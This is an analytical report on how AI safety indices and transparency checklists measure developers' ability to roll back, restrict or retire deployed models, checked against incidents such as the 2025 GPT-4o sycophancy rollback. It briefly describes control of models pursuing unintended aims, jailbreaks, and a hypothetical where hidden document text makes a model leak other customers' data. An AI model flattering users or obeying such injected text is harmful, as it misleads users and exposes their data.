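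Even when a released model was at fault, the entries have no standard format. They often give the company's public reaction, such as an apology, a promise of better safeguards or a denial of responsibility. To judge a correction, a reviewer would need to know when the company noticed the fault, how long it took to restrict or replace the model, and whether the change reached every route to users. The entries include these facts only if someone happened to report them. xAI's entry, for instance, includes press findings that Grok's separate app still made the kind of images the company said it had blocked on X. Two entries also contain survey answers about rollback and emergency drills.

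The grading scale for Current Harms makes it hard to reward a company for correcting a fault well. An A means "no meaningful safety failures", a C means "occasional moderate failures" and an F means "widespread failures". The scale also covers how well a company controls serious harms, but not how quickly or thoroughly it repairs a fault. A company that finds a fault, admits it and withdraws the model within a day could therefore get a lower grade than one with no known failures because it never looked for them.

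The reviewers' published comments on this domain are mostly about the harm. They mention the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, the sexualised images from Grok, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Only the comment on Alibaba, which says the company "properly addressed" its incident, is clearly about how well a company responded.

The Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications indicator, in the Information Sharing domain, covers companies' commitments to tell governments and other developers about serious incidents, and their record of doing so. Reporting is one step in correction, but a company can report an incident promptly and still fail to repair the model.

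Two more indicators belong to Safety Frameworks. The institute took this domain's structure from SaferAI, which also supplied some of the evidence, but the panel did its own grading. The first, Risk Treatment, covers a company's safeguards and whether it keeps monitoring them throughout a model's life. The entries differ widely in how much they cover what happens after release:

- Anthropic lists threat intelligence, monitoring after launch, and a bug bounty, which is a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting faults.
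- Google DeepMind's latest framework, version 3.1, provides for using what the company learns from incidents to improve its tools, training and response.
- Meta says that better methods of monitoring released models still need research.
- xAI says it monitors how people use Grok on X.
- OpenAI's entry on continuous monitoring is almost entirely about tests and reports that the company completes before deployment.

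The second, Risk Governance, covers who makes decisions about risk and who can challenge them. Most of the evidence is about who can release a model rather than who can withdraw one. Anthropic's chief executive has the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate for deployment. Meta's Chief AI Officer approves releases, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group that advises on safeguards. The institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI's framework mentions a temporary shutdown but doesn't specify who would order it.

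DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published frameworks, but they have signed Chinese industry commitments. One is to prepare emergency procedures for security incidents in their infrastructure, assign clear responsibilities and make improvements afterwards. This is more explicit about emergencies than some of the American frameworks, although it covers infrastructure security, not model behaviour. The panel gave companies without frameworks only a little credit for signing such commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference".

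The last of the five, Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions, is part of Existential Safety. It concerns a company's ability to detect and stop a model that pursues unintended aims while the company's own staff are using it. The institute looks for concrete plans tied to particular levels of ability and does not accept general statements. This is useful evidence about internal deployment, but a company could do well here and still have no way to replace the copies its business customers use.

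Some relevant facts appear under other headings. The bug bounty indicator, in Risk Assessment, includes how long companies take to deal with reported faults. xAI gives figures of about a day to sort a report and three weeks to resolve the problem, but its scheme excludes the behaviour of its models. Anthropic and OpenAI pay people who find ways to get dangerous biological information out of a model, but the evidence includes no timeline for fixing the weaknesses they find. The sheets also mention the planned retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano in October 2026, but only as part of the evidence on whether customers can retrain models.

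### How much an indicator can move a grade

If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator in a domain, the indicator on major incidents would make up 1/54 of a company's overall score, because it is one of nine indicators in Current Harms, which is one of six domains. Moving from an F to an A on that indicator, an increase of 4.0 points, would therefore add 4/54, or about 0.07, to the overall score.

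| Indicator | Share of domain | Share of overall score | Gain from moving F to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Safety Incidents & Response | 1/9 | 1/54 (1.9%) | 0.07 |
| Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | 1/10 | 1/60 (1.7%) | 0.07 |
| Risk Treatment | 1/4 | 1/24 (4.2%) | 0.17 |
| Risk Governance | 1/4 | 1/24 (4.2%) | 0.17 |
| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | 1/4 | 1/24 (4.2%) | 0.17 |

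The shares add up to 16%, but this overstates the weight of correction, since much of the evidence under the last three indicators is about other things. The shares differ because the institute groups its indicators into domains that each count for a sixth of the total, so an indicator in a domain of four counts for more than one in a domain of nine. On these assumptions, a company would gain more than twice as much from improving the written policies that count toward Risk Governance as from an equal improvement in its record on real incidents.

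A gain of 0.07 is tiny compared with the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but it would raise the overall grades of three companies that are just below a boundary. Anthropic would rise to B-, OpenAI to C+ and xAI to D-.

The weight of the incident indicator is unknown. A reviewer who thinks incidents matter most can base the Current Harms grade on them, while another who trusts benchmarks can almost ignore them. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and publishing them would do little to show the indicator's weight, because each is a single letter for a whole domain.

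One reviewer's influence also depends on how many people graded each domain, a number the institute's account of its method does not give. If three people graded Current Harms and one of them changed a company's grade from F to A, the company's overall score would rise by 0.22. If all seven graded it, the same change would add about 0.10. Either change is larger than the entire incident indicator could produce under equal weights.

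A comparison of Google DeepMind and xAI suggests that incidents sometimes count for much more than a ninth of the Current Harms grade. Their models had the same average scores on three of the four safety benchmarks, and xAI's did better on the fourth. The evidence on privacy and on protecting safeguards from retraining is also fairly similar. Yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F, so their scores were at least 1.3 points apart.

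That leaves watermarking, military work and incidents to explain most of the difference. With equal weights, each could contribute at most 0.44 points (4/9), so Google DeepMind would have needed close to an A on all three, and xAI close to an F. This is unlikely, since the reviewers criticised Google DeepMind over lawsuits about suicides. A better explanation is that Grok's production of sexualised images, including images of children, dominated their view of xAI. The institute reports that real-world harms pulled down the grades of companies with strong benchmark results. But it is unclear how much the reviewers marked xAI down for the harm and how much for its response.

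### Credit for weights that nobody can recall

Open-weights companies present a problem because the Future of Life Institute gives a company credit if people can download its most advanced model and run it on their own machines. This is part of the evidence for User Privacy, one of the indicators in Current Harms.

This is reasonable as a judgement about privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers need not send patients' records to the developer. But the developer also cannot recall the hospital's copy if the model turns out to give dangerous advice about drug doses.

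Another indicator in the same domain, Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning, counts downloadable weights against a company. Fine-tuning is additional training, which can remove a model's safeguards. According to the evidence for this indicator, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have all released the weights of their most advanced models without protections against such tampering. A reviewer could therefore both credit and penalise a company for releasing its weights. Depending on the reviewer, the two might cancel out, or one might count for much more. Neither indicator's definition covers whether the developer can correct a model after releasing it.

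Mistral thinks the index is unfair to companies like it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the company's argument that businesses using open weights can decide how to deploy a model and build in the safety controls they need. Mistral also warns against letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

This argument is partly right. A business with its own copy can restrict it, go back to an earlier version or switch it off without waiting for Mistral. It can also keep using a version that suits it after the developer has replaced it. In that sense, open weights transfer the capacity for correction from the developer to whoever runs the model. A competent business may use that capacity well, but a careless one may never hear about a fault, and a criminal would not want to fix it. The index grades developers,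 and a developer that cannot reach the copies in use has lost part of its capacity to correct them, even if its customers have gained some.

Open weights also don't explain Mistral's low grade well, because Z.ai releases the weights of its most advanced model too, and it got a C- for Current Harms while Mistral got an F. On AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, Z.ai's model had the highest score of the eight tested, at 0.94, and Mistral's had the lowest, at 0.40.

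### Expert discretion and its limits

The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights because it wants reviewers to emphasise whatever they consider most critical. The grade for xAI supports this approach. Under equal weights, the four benchmarks would make up nearly half of the Current Harms grade, and xAI's respectable results on them would have partly offset a very serious incident. Experts can judge that one failure matters more than several test scores, and they can respond to events that nobody foresaw when choosing the indicators.

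The disadvantage is that readers cannot break the grade down into smaller scores, as they can with a SaferAI total. The institute publishes its evidence, so readers can form their own view of an incident, but the panel gives no score for the incident to compare it with. The institute tries to keep the reviewers consistent by describing what each letter means and asking them to grade against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies, but the descriptions are too broad to determine how much credit a fast rollback should earn.

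How reviewers use their discretion also depends on who they are. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. This may lower grades overall, though it needn't favour one company over another. The panel's experience is a more specific concern when it judges whether companies can correct deployed models. The reviewers' published biographies cover machine learning research, governance and advocacy, but none mentions running a large online service or handling its emergencies. The institute acknowledges that its panel cannot cover every relevant area of expertise.

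Even better reviewers would have had little evidence to use, because the institute relies mainly on public information. It chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. For example, it does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, since they rarely disclose this. A similar lack of disclosure may explain why the index does not include the results of rollback tests.

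The institute also admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to take companies' official statements as true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the grades are averages of expert assessments, not the results of an independent audit of systems in use.

Z.ai's results suggest that a sign that a company can correct its deployed models may do little to raise its grades if it publishes few policies. The Future of Life Institute lists "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among Z.ai's strengths, and lists no such strength for the other eight companies. Z.ai still got a D- for Safety Frameworks, an F for Governance & Accountability and a D- overall. The institute's first recommendation to Z.ai is to publish a full safety framework and governance structure.

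## What companies report about rollback and emergency drills

The Future of Life Institute probably credits Z.ai with incident-response infrastructure because of the company's answer to one survey question about emergencies. This question is the index's most direct measure of correction capacity, because it covers what a company has built and tested and sets a time limit for replacing a model. Published safety frameworks are rarely this detailed. However, the institute doesn't ask for proof, and only two companies have ever ticked any of the specific options.

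### Five options

The institute asks which elements of an "AI emergency response capability" a company has put in place. The company can tick as many of these as apply:

- Rollback: the company can return a deployed model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours. It has successfully tested a full rollback in the past 12 months, including on models its own staff use.
- Restriction: it can quickly tighten a model's safeguards or switch off particular abilities, such as web browsing, worldwide. It has tested this in the past 12 months too, again including internal use.
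- Drill: it has held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months.
- Plan: it has a formal written plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold that triggers the response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
- Government contact: it has a 24-hour protocol for reaching the relevant government agencies, with points of contact for particular risks such as biological or cyber threats.

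A company can also tick "none of the above", or tick "other" and use a text box for links and explanations.

Of the five options, rollback and restriction are ways of acting on a fault, the plan sets out who decides, and the government contact is for reporting. A good drill would practise all of these together. The options cover detection only through the plan's threshold, and none requires a company to check that a repair has worked. A company could therefore tick all five and still be slow to notice a fault, or return a model to service without retesting it.

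### The answers in 2026

Z.ai ticked all five options and added no links or explanation.

OpenAI ticked "other" and wrote that it can "rapidly roll back model deployments globally" and restrict what a model does, for example by limiting its use of tools. It cited one case, the 2025 rollback of an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. It also described formal incident plans, with thresholds for escalation, response leads and staff on call.

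This comes close to three of the five options, but OpenAI left out some details those options require. It gave no time limit for a rollback, did not mention models used internally and reported no test of its restrictions. It wrote nothing about drills or government contacts. In reply to a different question, it said it has no written policy of notifying an outside body when a model exceeds its own limit for unacceptable risk.

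Anthropic also ticked "other" and referred readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework and its transparency hub, which partly answer the question. By the institute's account, the Frontier Compliance Framework provides for an "AI Incident Commander", a response team with relevant experts, periodic staff training and reports to the authorities within legal deadlines. The transparency hub lists how many accounts Anthropic has banned, which is evidence that it restricts individual users. The institute's summaries of these documents do not mention rollback tests or drills.

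Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey but appear to have left this question blank. In the same part of the survey, Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its safety framework, and Meta reported that it had substantially implemented its own. The survey's instructions let companies skip a question if answering would be "difficult/inconvenient". The other four companies, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not return the survey.

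### Changes since 2025

The same question, with the same options, appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | All except the drill | All five (probably) | All five |
| xAI | Rollback and restriction | Blank (probably) | No survey |
| OpenAI | Own description | Own description | Own description |
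| Anthropic | No survey | Reference to documents | Links to documents |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Blank |
| DeepSeek | No survey | No survey | No survey |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No survey | No survey |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No survey |

The entries for Z.ai and xAI are uncertain. The Winter 2025 edition contains one full set of ticks, which is very likely Z.ai's because the company gave the same answer in 2026. If so, xAI gave no answer.

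Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, claimed every measure except a drill in the first of these editions. Its later answers imply that it held one in the second half of 2025. It has not described the drill, so outsiders don't know whether staff took a model out of service or talked through a hypothetical case.

xAI has gone from a partial answer to none. In Summer 2025 it claimed to have tested both rollback and restriction, but did not tick the written plan. On its own account, then, it had the tools to correct a model but no formal plan for when to use them or who would be in charge. Those tests would have taken place in the year before the survey, and xAI has apparently reported none since.

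OpenAI has submitted nearly the same text three times, with two small but informative changes. In Summer 2025 it was still working on protocols specifically for AI safety incidents, and by the winter it listed them among its formal plans. In both 2025 editions it wrote that the GPT-4o rollback had happened "within the last year", but in 2026 it wrote "last year". Elsewhere in the 2026 survey, OpenAI mentions something it published in early May, so the April 2025 rollback was probably more than 12 months old when it answered, too old to meet the time limit in the rollback option. OpenAI cited no newer example.

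More companies now take part in the survey, but this has added little information about emergencies. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency". Of the five, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not answered the previous survey. On this question, one referred readers to its documents and the other gave no answer. Meta joined in 2026 and also left the question blank.

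### What a tick can show

The question has advantages over reading policies. SaferAI rewarded NVIDIA for promising drills, whereas the Future of Life Institute asks whether a company has held one. A company that ticks the box is making a factual claim about a past event. An employee who knows that no drill took place can contradict it, and a journalist can ask for the date. The options on rollback and restriction also cover internal use.

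The main weakness is that the Future of Life Institute doesn't check the answers, and at least one of Z.ai's other answers was doubtful. In Summer 2025 the company ticked a box saying it had published a safety framework and was implementing it. In the same edition, the institute urged it to publish the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. By 2026 Z.ai answered that it had not published one. It may have misread the earlier question or counted an internal document. Anyone could spot this error by looking for the framework, but outsiders have no similar way to check whether a company has tested a rollback.

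Each tick also combines several claims. A company can truthfully tick the rollback option only if it can replace the model worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this in the past year on both internal and public copies.

A company might run a test that replaces the model in its own app in 40 minutes but leaves out the coding agents its staff use. A cautious company would leave the box empty and explain the test under "other", while a less cautious one would tick the box because the test went well. The item is therefore unreliable, since two companies with the same ability would give different answers. This could explain part of the contrast between OpenAI and Z.ai, although OpenAI could have ticked some boxes and added its explanation as well.

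The question does not specify when the 12 hours begin, so the limit is less strict than it looks. If they begin when the company decides to roll back, a company that took a week to notice the fault could still qualify. Twelve hours may also be too long for some faults. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case of the hijacked requests, the team ordered a shutdown about four hours after the trouble started.

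The word "globally" is hard to apply to companies that publish their weights, as Z.ai does. Z.ai may have answered honestly about the copies it hosts, but its tick cannot be true of every copy in use. The question has no separate option for companies that publish weights, and Z.ai did not use the text box to explain which copies its answer covered.

### What a blank can show

No company's published answer in the three editions is "none of the above". Some companies may still have none of the five elements, because a company can skip the question or the whole survey.

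A company might also have the ability but prefer not to discuss it. The institute publishes all the answers and tells companies not to include anything confidential. A security team may not want attackers to know how it responds to an emergency. Lawyers might also object, because if a company states that it can replace any model within hours, people suing it over a chatbot's behaviour could ask why it did not replace that chatbot sooner.

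For some companies, there is other evidence that they can do at least part of what the question covers. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in 2024, so it has restricted a deployed model at least once. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have never returned the survey, but Chinese rules require them to remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report to the authorities. They presumably have some way of contacting officials, though perhaps not outside working hours.

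Treating a blank as a zero would therefore be unfair to these companies, but assuming that a large company has everything on the list would be equally wrong. Google DeepMind has left the question blank twice, and its restriction of Gemini does not show that it has held a drill or tested a rollback on its internal models.

### Five ticks and a D-

The emergency question seems to count for little in the index. Z.ai scored 0.62 overall (an F) when it ticked four of the five options. Its score rose to 1.12 (a D) in the winter, when it probably ticked all five, and fell to 0.88 (a D-) in 2026. Meta left the question blank in 2026 and still finished ahead of Z.ai, and Anthropic came first without ticking any of the options.

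The index covers much more than emergencies, and Z.ai does badly on most of it, so the low grade is not a mistake. But the Future of Life Institute makes little use of Z.ai's survey answers even where they are plainly relevant. Under the indicator on reporting serious incidents to governments, the institute fills Z.ai's entry with the same summary of Chinese regulations it gives for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It leaves out Z.ai's claim to have a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies, which would have distinguished the company from the other two. The reviewers could have found the claim in the full survey answers, but the published grades don't show whether any of them considered it.

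Returning the survey, by contrast, is itself an indicator under Information Sharing. Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have left the emergency question blank, but they get the same entry as Z.ai for that indicator, "Survey Response Submitted".

Reviewers have good reason to give little credit for a ticked box without evidence. If ticked boxes raised grades, every company would have an incentive to tick them, and companies that answered honestly would be at a disadvantage. Yet the index has an entire domain for promises in published frameworks, so a company can gain more by promising to respond well in future than by reporting that it has already practised.

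The institute could make the answers more useful by asking for a few facts with each tick. For a rollback test, these might be the date, the model, the time from the decision to the last replacement, and the routes covered. A company could give these without helping an attacker much. OpenAI partly did this by linking to its public account of the GPT-4o rollback, which readers can compare with what users and journalists reported at the time. Although OpenAI did not tick the box, its account is therefore better evidence that it can roll back a model than Z.ai's tick is for Z.ai.

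## Checklists that cover deprecation, version histories and monitoring

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has an item on deprecation, the planned retirement of a model, while the Future of Life Institute has no indicator for it. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.) The transparency index also has items on change logs and on how developers find out about problems after release. These items are narrow, and the index publishes each company's answers, so readers can check almost every point it awards. But a point only means that the company has disclosed something, which for deprecation may be a promise to remove models slowly.

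### A hundred yes-or-no items

The index has 100 items, each worth one point, with no partial credit. Each item has a definition, notes on what earns the point and an invented example of a good answer. The team asks developers to submit reports that answer each item. Of the 19 developers contacted for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 did so. In 2025 only seven of 23 agreed, a fall from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The team used public documents to write reports for six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

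It also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources for those six companies. The agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed for an average of 13 items per company, especially items about how companies distribute their models and deal with problems after release. A company may therefore lack a point only because neither the researchers nor the agent found the relevant page.

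Two team members score every item separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, compared with about 85% in each earlier edition. Each item has only two possible scores, so two people awarding points at random, at the rate the first-round scores imply, would agree by chance about 57% of the time. The scorers discussed their 138 disagreements until they reached a consensus, and wrote down their reasons.

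Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond, though many discussions by email and in meetings lasted longer. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 19 items, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company can therefore raise its score by pointing out a document the scorers overlooked or by disclosing something new.

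### What happened to the deprecation item

The hundred original items come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and the team used them again in 2024. The list in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) includes separate items for version numbering, a change log, a deprecation policy and a monitoring mechanism. A company could also earn a point for explaining how users can appeal when it penalises them for breaking its usage policy. Appeals matter for correction because a developer that blocks accounts in a hurry will probably block some innocent users.

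The team rewrote the list for 2025 and left only nine items unchanged. Version numbering and deprecation now share one item, called "versioning protocol". A company gets the point if it discloses how it labels, updates and retires versions, and how it tells users about them. The change log still has its own item. The team dropped the appeals item, and the section on usage policies now has items on how often a company enforces its rules and how those rules vary by region.

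A group of seven items on "post-deployment monitoring" replaces the old monitoring item. They cover bug bounties, a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, procedures for reporting security incidents and misuse, cooperation with governments, and feedback from users.

Wan and colleagues found large differences between the main developers on these nine points.

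| Company | Versioning and deprecation | Change log | Monitoring (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All 13 companies that the team scored got the point for the change log item, which requires a version-by-version record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements". The entries that the scorers quoted for Anthropic are about new models and features, such as the ability of Claude Haiku 3.5 to analyse images. A company could leave every withdrawal out of its log and still get the point.

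Amazon gets no point for versioning because it discloses less than it did in 2024. That year it told the team that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said that it does not publish a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models, although its cloud service, Bedrock, gives each model a life-cycle stage. Customers have less to rely on than before, but Amazon may be just as able to retire a model.

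### Points for having nothing

According to the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a company can get the point on four of the seven monitoring items by stating that it has nothing to disclose. A developer could therefore score four out of seven, the same as Anthropic, by stating that it has no bug bounty, no process for receiving reports of flaws, no legal protection for researchers and no cooperation with governments.

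This is reasonable in an index of transparency, because a truthful answer of "none" is useful to customers and regulators. But it means the monitoring score doesn't measure how well a company monitors its models.

OpenAI's five points are mixed evidence of its capacity to correct deployed models. It got one for a bug bounty that excluded jailbreak prompts (wording that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards) and hallucinations, which are among the most common faults in a model's behaviour. It got another for cooperating with governments on tests after deployment, but its answer describes giving the American and British AI institutes "early checkpoints and launch-candidate versions", which sounds like testing before release. The scorers also gave it the point for protecting researchers, though they noted that the policy was unclear about people who study the model's behaviour.

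OpenAI's answer on security incidents is more informative because it describes parts of a working incident response: a security team on call around the clock, live updates on a public status page, and an analysis of the cause within five business days of recovery. Readers can check the status page for the updates. The item covers attacks from outside, such as data breaches, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI responds the same way when a model misbehaves without being attacked.

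One of the two points OpenAI missed was for user feedback. Users can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and report problems through a form, but OpenAI publishes no summary of what they report. Publishing one would make the company more transparent but would not help it notice faults sooner.

The usage-policy items are relevant to restriction. In 2024 OpenAI described how its reviewers and automated systems identify misuse, and how it warns, suspends or bans people who keep breaking the rules. Wan and colleagues found much less on this in the document for its o3 model, which mentions that the model can refuse to make an image. But elsewhere in its 2025 answers, OpenAI described live monitoring for dangerous patterns, which leads to action against particular accounts, so it seems to have kept the practice.

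### One assessor's judgement

Stein-Perlman is the only scorer for AI Lab Watch. He lists actions that he thinks companies should take to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and collects public information on whether companies are taking them. He groups these criteria into categories and weights the criteria and categories by importance. Readers can click on a score to see details about the company.

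Stein-Perlman (2025) scores companies on several categories, including planning for the possibility that "dangerous capabilities appear soon and safety isn’t easy". In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 26% on this, Anthropic 14%, and the other five companies 1% or less. Another category is preparing to protect model weights and code from the most capable state-level attackers, and no company scored above 5%.

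Both categories mainly concern models much more powerful than those of 2025. A plan for pulling a released model might earn some credit under planning, but a company could be very good at rolling back a faulty chatbot and still score close to zero. Security against theft is more clearly linked to correction, because a developer can't restrict or withdraw a stolen copy.

A single assessor can more easily apply the same standard to every company, but without a second set of scores, nobody can measure how reliable the ratings are. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader called it silly to base percentages on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question is fair, because while a reader can trace SaferAI's percentages to a published scale and a quotation from the company's framework, a low score on AI Lab Watch depends much more on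 what Stein-Perlman thinks an adequate company would be doing.

The ratings also stop at September 2025, though Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he might return to the project or hand it to someone else. They are still a useful record of what companies had disclosed by then, but they don't reflect the incidents of 2026.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

A published retirement schedule or plan does not show that a company can remove a model at once. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o partly illustrates this. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for consumer users the same day. Many of them had grown attached to the older model's manner and protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

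OpenAI still deserved its versioning point after the August removal, because it earned the point for a policy that covers developers who use the API. People using ChatGPT had no such policy, so OpenAI could remove their model overnight. Developers can choose a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4", which always leads to the latest version, or by a name with a date in it, which leads to a pinned version that doesn't change. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it removes a pinned version, and says that it often gives six.

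OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from its own app is in one way better evidence of correction capacity than any deprecation schedule, because the company withdrew a very popular model in a single day. But the conditions were easy, since OpenAI had chosen the date and had a replacement ready. In an emergency, it might have to act at night with only an older model to fall back on. OpenAI also left GPT-4o available through the API, so the episode isn't evidence that it could have removed the model everywhere it was offered.

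We can learn more from GPT-4o's return about the decision to withdraw a model than about the technical work. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to pull a model that other businesses depended on, but much of the pressure to restore GPT-4o came from individuals who liked it. They might have protested just as loudly if OpenAI had removed it because of a fault, especially one that was part of its appeal. In April, OpenAI had rolled back an update that made the same model excessively flattering.

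OpenAI's decision in August to bring back a product that customers missed was normal business. Nobody had to weigh a serious fault against the complaints, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI would restore a dangerous model if enough people complained. Still, a company that expects a protest may take longer to decide, and none of the checklist items would detect that delay.

### Why notice and speed conflict

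Customers want notice because even a better model can break a product that relies on the old one's behavior, such as always answering in a certain format. Pinned versions protect customers from sudden changes. Anthropic promises at least six months' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The documentation also states that versions with the same date are identical on every platform and do not change.

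Fixed, dated versions make a fault easier to trace. If one dated version of Claude has a problem, Anthropic knows that the copies on Amazon's and Google's cloud services have it too. However, Anthropic can't repair that version without breaking its promise not to change it. It has to release a new version, then either wait for customers to switch or retire the old one. Customers who use a general model name move automatically, typically within a week of a new release, but those who pinned the old version stay on it.

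Suppose an insurer has spent two months testing its claims software with a pinned version of a developer's model. The developer discovers that hidden text in a document can make this version reveal other customers' data. The insurer would like six months to test a replacement, but the people whose data is at risk would want the version withdrawn the same day. Keeping its promise of advance notice would mean the developer leaves a known fault in service, while breaking it might leave the insurer unable to process claims and would make other customers trust the developer's schedules less.

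A long notice period can make this choice harder over time because it encourages businesses to build more on each version, so a sudden withdrawal does more damage. If a developer becomes known for sudden removals, customers who fear losing a model also have a reason to prefer open weights.

The index does not directly reward longer notice. It gives the same point for OpenAI's three months as for Anthropic's six, and the scoring notes set no minimum. But the example answer has six months' notice, and Wan and colleagues observed that IBM's answers closely follow the format of the examples. The notes do not require a company to explain when it would remove a version without notice, and neither OpenAI's answer nor Anthropic's does so.

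In a deprecation policy, a developer could promise long notice for ordinary retirements and state separately when it may remove a version at once, who can order the removal, and which model customers would get instead. OpenAI already emails teams that have recently used a model it is about to retire, and it could warn teams about a faulty model in the same way.

Anthropic added a different kind of commitment in 2025, partly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models. Before retiring a model, it will interview the model about its deployment and any preferences it has, and keep the transcript with Anthropic's analysis. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for people moving between models. It will also keep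 its models' weights for as long as the company exists, according to a summary by OwnYourAI.

Keeping the weights helps with rollback because Anthropic will always have an earlier version to return to, though it would still need enough computing power to run it. The interviews could delay a withdrawal if Anthropic insisted on holding them first. But since it keeps the weights, it could take a faulty model out of service immediately and interview it later.

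## Real corrections compared with the scores

Five incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI since April 2025 are documented well enough to compare with the scores. For each, one can work out at least roughly who noticed the fault, how long that took, how soon the company acted, whether the fix covered every way users could access the model, and what the company disclosed.

A company may be slow to correct a model because it hasn't noticed the fault or has no quick way to replace the model. It may also be able to act sooner but decide not to, perhaps because it thinks the fault is minor or doesn't want to lose customers. The indices rarely separate ability from willingness, but the timing of real events sometimes shows whether the company could have acted sooner.

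### A day to restore GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched usage data and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

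OpenAI found the fault within about three days of starting the release and acted the same day. The change to the prompt contained the harm while the slower rollback removed its cause. OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the same week as the rollback, and the longer account on 2 May. In the short post, it reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

The rollback took 24 hours, twice the limit for a worldwide rollback in the Future of Life Institute's survey, so this case would not have justified ticking that option. OpenAI says it took that time to keep the service stable and avoid new faults, so it might go faster if a model were dangerous. Its account covers only ChatGPT, not the models its own staff use.

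OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users in a trial liked the new version, so the company went ahead. Its release process had no test for flattery. One likely cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial, which made it poorly suited to finding the problem.

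### Four weeks of worse answers from Claude

Anthropic took longer to notice a fault in the summer of 2025. On 5 August it began mistakenly sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the share at about 0.8% of requests to that model. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model discard the most likely next word.

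Then, on 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first bug much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request go to the wrong server.

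Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. The company's tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

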